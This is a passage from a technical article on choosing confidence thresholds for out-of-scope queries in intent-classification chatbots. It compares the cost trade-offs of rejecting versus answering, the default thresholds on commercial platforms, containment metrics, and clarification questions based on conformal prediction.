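The left side is the benefit on out-of-scope queries, and the right side is the net loss on in-scope ones. If the errors are equally harmful, $k$ is 1 and the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if more than a third of all queries are out-of-scope. The table gives the break-even share for other values of $k$, and for using a threshold of 0.70 instead of none.

| Cost of a wrong answer, in rejections | 0.70 beats no threshold above | 0.75 beats 0.70 above |
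|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% out-of-scope | 33.3% out-of-scope |
| 2 | 1.2% | 14.3% |
| 3 | Any share | 5.3% |
| 4 | Any share | Any share |

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a rejection, Chow's rule also gives a threshold of 0.75. Out-of-scope traffic justifies the same threshold at lower ratios. In the example, where one query in six is out-of-scope, the threshold is worth using once a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a rejection.

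Correct refusals may not be free, since a human agent's time costs the same whether or not the chatbot could have handled the request. If all refusals cost the same, the stricter threshold never saves money when a wrong answer costs as much as a refusal. If a wrong answer costs three times as much, the stricter threshold breaks even when 7.7% of queries are out of scope, compared with 5.3% when correct refusals are free.

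Each further tightening of the threshold also tends to reduce accuracy by more than the last. When Kim and Kim adjusted only the threshold on their task with 1,500 Alexa skills, lowering the limit on false acceptances from 2% to 1.5% reduced accuracy by 1.7 points. Lowering it from 1.5% to 1% reduced accuracy by another 2.4 points.

### What developers rarely have

The calculation depends on the out-of-scope share of real traffic, which test sets predict poorly. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, then at the example's error rates a chatbot with CLINC150's mix (18% out-of-scope) should keep the threshold at 0.70, and all three HINT3 businesses (42% to 72%) should raise it to 0.75. The share can also change quickly, such as when a bank advertises a product its chatbot doesn't cover.

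A developer can estimate the share of out-of-scope queries by labelling a random sample of live queries. With 400 queries and a true share of 20%, the estimate would usually be within four percentage points of the true share. Choosing between two thresholds takes more data, because the sample would contain only about 80 out-of-scope queries, and raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 would change the outcome for only about five of them.

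Many chatbots launch without any labelled out-of-scope queries, as Qian and colleagues report from IBM's platform. Once a chatbot is running, its logs are a good source of them. Microsoft suggests sorting the queries that triggered the fallback message into supported requests the software missed, ideas for new topics, and irrelevant messages. The missed requests are false rejections, so counting them shows how many supported queries the threshold rejects. The fallback log contains no false acceptances, so developers also need to check a sample of accepted queries.

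A single threshold is also stricter for some intents than for others. Setting a separate threshold for each intent, as Wu and colleagues do, would help, but it requires out-of-scope examples for every intent.

The platform's own tests may not show how many supported queries a threshold rejects. Microsoft says the threshold has no effect on test-set evaluation in conversational language understanding, its tool for building intent classifiers. A developer who relies on that evaluation could set a very strict threshold without seeing any extra false rejections.

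### Containment rate

Businesses often judge a chatbot by its containment rate, which Qian and colleagues define as the share of conversations not passed to a human agent for quality reasons. They say accuracy on supported queries is the best predictor of containment before launch. Businesses also want out-of-scope queries to reach a human quickly, so Qian and colleagues treat containment as something to balance against rejection.

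Containment is risky as the only target, because a customer who gets an irrelevant answer and gives up may count as contained. A lenient threshold can therefore raise the containment rate while making the service worse.

Their own system lowers a query's confidence score when the query looks unfamiliar. It finds the distance $d$ from the query to the nearest stored training example and calculates

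$$\text{final score} = (1 - f(d)) \times \text{confidence}$$

At distances of 0.5 or more, $f(d)$ is simply $d$. At shorter distances, it follows a curve that keeps the reduction small, so familiar queries lose little confidence. A query with a confidence of 0.6 and a distance of 0.7 gets a final score of $0.6 \times (1 - 0.7) = 0.18$, just below the product's default threshold of 0.2. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that the optimal rule adds the two scores, though multiplying them is convenient.

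The table compares this method with a threshold on the top confidence score alone.

| Data and method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | FAR when FRR is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets, top score | 85.9% | 65.2% | 44.5% |
| All datasets, lowered score | 86.4% | 79.3% | 27.2% |
| HINT3, top score | 75.1% | 43.7% | 73.7% |
| HINT3, lowered score | 69.4% | 54.9% | 71.0% |

Overall, the method caught many more out-of-scope queries without losing in-scope accuracy, though it also had out-of-scope examples to learn from. On HINT3, however, it lowered in-scope accuracy by almost six points. When both methods rejected 5% of supported queries, its advantage in out-of-scope recall on HINT3 shrank to less than three points, so much of its higher recall there came from rejecting queries more readily.

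Before releasing the method, Qian and colleagues ran it in the background on 10% of live traffic for several months. The top confidence score changed by less than 10% for more than 85% of queries. They wanted the scores to stay stable because developers use them to decide when to ask a question or call a human, and a sudden shift would disrupt those decisions. They don't report the effect on containment.

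### Default thresholds on commercial platforms

According to Qian and colleagues, only a small fraction of developers on IBM's platform tune the threshold, so the default matters a great deal. IBM's default in the table comes from their 2023 paper. The others come from the documentation of Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Cognigy, and from Uniphore's *NLU Model Threshold*.

| Platform | Default | Below the default |
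|---|---|---|
| IBM's assistant platform | 0.2 | The query counts as out-of-scope |
| Google Dialogflow CX | 0.3 | A "no match" event starts |
| Amazon Lex | 0.4 | The fallback intent moves to the top of the list, if the developer has set one up |
| Microsoft orchestration workflow | 0.5 | "None" replaces the top intent |
| Cognigy | 0.4 and 0.2 | The bot can ask for confirmation between the two values and rejects below 0.2 |
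| Uniphore | 70 and 30 out of 100 | The bot detects no intent below 30 |

If the scores were true probabilities, single thresholds of 0.2 to 0.5 would suit a business for which a wrong answer is only 1.25 to 2 times as bad as a rejection. But the scales aren't comparable. IBM's scores don't add up to one, and AWS's *nluIntentConfidence* describes the Lex score as relative and warns that it may change as Lex improves. A threshold that works well today could be too strict after an update.

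Sometimes no threshold works because the classifier gives out-of-scope queries very high scores. Microsoft's *Best practices for conversational language understanding* describes an app with intents for sports, weather and alarms. It classified "Who built the Eiffel Tower?" as sports with a score of 0.90 and "Do I look good to you today?" as weather with a score of 1.00. One remedy is a training option that reserves some of the probability for out-of-scope queries. This slightly lowers the scores of supported queries, so Microsoft tells developers who use the option to set the threshold to 0. Keeping an old threshold of 0.5 would probably cause the chatbot to reject more supported queries than before.

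Platforms also differ in what the chatbot does after a rejection. By default, Copilot Studio, another Microsoft chatbot builder, asks the customer to rephrase at most twice and then hands over to a person, according to Microsoft's *Configure the system fallback topic*. ServiceNow's chatbot can try a keyword search, according to the company's *Natural Language Understanding topic discovery logic in Virtual Agent*. Lex can send low-confidence queries to a language model, a form of the routing described earlier, but this option is off by default.

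### Asking instead of refusing

A chatbot can also ask what the customer meant. In the earlier example of an assistant with three intents, "can you call me a different name" had a 60.4% chance of being about the user's name and a 36.6% chance of being about the assistant's. A threshold of 70% rejects the query, but a question offering both options would have a 97% chance of including the right one.

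Cognigy uses two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.4. If a request to book a flight scores 0.3 and the developer has written a confirmation question for that intent, the bot asks "Did you mean to book a flight?" Without a confirmation question, the bot accepts the request, which in effect lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2.

A chatbot can sometimes use what the business already knows about a customer to choose between two intents with similar scores. AWS describes a banking bot with two intents that score 0.75 and 0.72. The bot asks whether the customer means a credit card or a checking account, but if the customer has only one account, it gives that balance without asking.

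Asking users to clarify what they meant also has drawbacks. Microsoft warns that chatbots with overlapping topics ask more "did you mean" questions, and that these questions often end with a handover to a human. AWS's *Resolve ambiguous user inputs with Intent Disambiguation* limits the list of suggested intents to between two and five, with a default of three.

den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, use conformal prediction to decide when to ask and which intents to offer. This technique turns a classifier's scores into a set of intents that contains the right one with a chosen probability, $1-\alpha$. Their simplest version, which worked best, has five steps:

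1. Run the trained classifier on $n$ labelled in-scope queries that it has not seen.
2. For each query, calculate one minus the probability of the correct intent.
3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new query, keep every intent whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$.
5. If one intent remains, act on it. If there are two to seven, ask the customer to choose. If there are more, ask for a new wording or call a human.

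With 199 queries and a target of 95%, $\hat{q}$ is the 190th value. If that value is 0.70, the chatbot keeps every intent whose probability is at least 30%. It then acts on "please lock the doors" immediately, but when a customer asks to change a name, it asks which one.

The method needs no retraining. Its guarantee holds on average over all queries, so it can fail for a particular intent. It also holds only if live queries resemble the labelled ones. The table shows some of the results, with rejected queries left out of the third column.

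| Test data | Target | Right intent in the set | One intent left | Average options per question | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, in-scope only | 99% | 99% | 97% | 2.7 | 0% |
| BANKING77, BERT | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| BANKING77, Dialogflow CX | 90% | 91% | 66% | 2.6 | 2% |
| Private Dutch banking data | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

On CLINC150, the chatbot would hardly ever need to ask the customer a question. On the private banking data, which is probably the closest of these to a working chatbot, it could act immediately on only about a quarter of queries. Always listing the five most likely intents included the right one just as often on the banking data, so the benefit was that the chatbot asked shorter questions and didn't need to ask any for that quarter of queries. The study measured the contents of the questions but not how customers responded to them.

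The guarantee doesn't cover out-of-scope queries, because no intent in the set could be correct for them. In the three-intent example, the chatbot would still act on "please clean the car windows", which scored 88.3%. It would respond to the question about sports teams by asking which name to change or which device to control.

On CLINC150, the standard version detected out-of-scope queries with an F1 of only 0.07. When den Hengst and colleagues used out-of-scope examples to choose $\alpha$ and the maximum number of options, F1 rose to 0.91. But they warn that a chatbot with those settings would ask relatively many questions, with relatively long lists of options. Better rejection would therefore mean more questions for customers with supported requests. Adding "none of these" to each list would at least give customers with unsupported requests a way out, and each query that led to that choice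 would be a likely out-of-scope example for tuning the threshold.
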